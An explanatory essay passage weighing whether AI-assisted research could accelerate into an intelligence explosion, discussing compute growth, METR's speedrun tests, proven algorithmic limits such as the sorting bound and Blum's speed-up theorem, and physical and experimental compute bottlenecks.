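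The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year through higher spending, better chips and better algorithms. The index has therefore risen about as much as one would expect from these sources. AI assistance may already be contributing to the progress in algorithms, but the index shows no sign of further acceleration from it.

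Evidence from inside Anthropic is mixed. The company's own assessment found no sustained twofold speed-up, but METR later estimated a doubling, at least on well-specified tasks. Even if that estimate is right, we cannot infer r from it, because a tool that makes every researcher twice as productive raises k, and progress could then continue at the new pace without accelerating further.

Companies are using much more AI in their research. Willison (2026), a software developer with a widely read blog, reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. The chart doesn't measure how much progress this spending produces. If OpenAI's progress has not sped up nearly as much, most of the extra AI work must be duplicating effort, waiting for something else, or producing results of little value.

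Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. It can clear the low branches quickly, but further progress depends on how high it can reach. METR tested this on the nanoGPT speedrun. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, people needed roughly 16 hours of work for each further 1% gain in speed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve code that people had already optimised 77 times or more, and the models contributed little.

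### Limits, near and remote

For a few tasks, mathematicians have proved how good a program can get. A program that sorts n items by comparing them in pairs has to distinguish between n × (n − 1) × … × 1 possible orders, a number written n!. Each comparison has two outcomes, so m comparisons can distinguish at most 2^m orders. The program therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case.

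Sorting a million items by comparing them in pairs takes at least about 18.49 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, a method from 1945, never needs more than about 18.95 million, so no AI could reduce that maximum by more than about 2.5%. An AI could still make each comparison faster, or sort numbers digit by digit without comparing them at all.

Few limits are this close. Nobody has proved a comparable limit for training a language model, so today's methods could be close to the best possible or a million times less efficient. Some parts of the process do have nearby limits. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity, so it can become at most twice as fast. They expect AI to improve such parts first, which could produce a "growth spurt" that ends when the parts it can't improve make up most of the cost.

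In 1967, the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program. For any program that solves such a problem, there is another that takes only about the logarithm of the first one's running time on all but finitely many inputs. Where the first program takes 2^100 steps, the second takes about 100, and a third improves on the second in the same way.

Blum's theorem shows that for some problems, every program can be replaced by a faster one, but it gives no usable method for doing so. Blum constructed these problems to have this property, and the replacement may be faster only on inputs too large for anyone to use. He later proved that no general procedure can turn a program into one that is significantly faster on nearly all inputs, so a self-improving system would still have to search for each improvement.

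More computing power also does little for some problems. If a program has to try every combination of a series of yes-or-no choices, each additional choice doubles the work, so a thousand times more computing power lets it handle only about ten more choices. Genewein and colleagues note that good approximations are enough for many problems of this kind, and a better AI might find better ones.

Physical limits are mostly far off. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature must release at least 3 × 10^−21 joules of heat. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, uses about 7 × 10^−13 joules for a typical arithmetic operation, over 200 million times as much, although each operation erases many bits. Ord mentions a still more distant limit, the energy available from our solar system's only star. He thinks silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data could reach their limits long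 before that.

The nearest general limit is probably the computing power and time that experiments need. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. If a laboratory had a thousand times as many AI researchers but the same chips, each could run only a thousandth as many experiments. Better researchers might need fewer experiments because they would choose more informative ones. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how far research labour can replace computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues judge its findings inconclusive.

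In a summary of their paper, Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could keep getting faster. This is a good answer if small experiments are enough. But Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that much algorithmic progress has helped large training runs more than small ones. If so, a laboratory might need more and more computing power to benefit from its new ideas, or even to find out whether they work.

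A more capable AI can earn a company the money to buy more chips, which creates a second feedback loop. This loop depends on factories, power supplies and public consent. In the United States, local opposition stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Research on new chips and materials also involves physical experiments. Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI could propose ideas at digital speed and still have to wait for a chemical reaction to finish.
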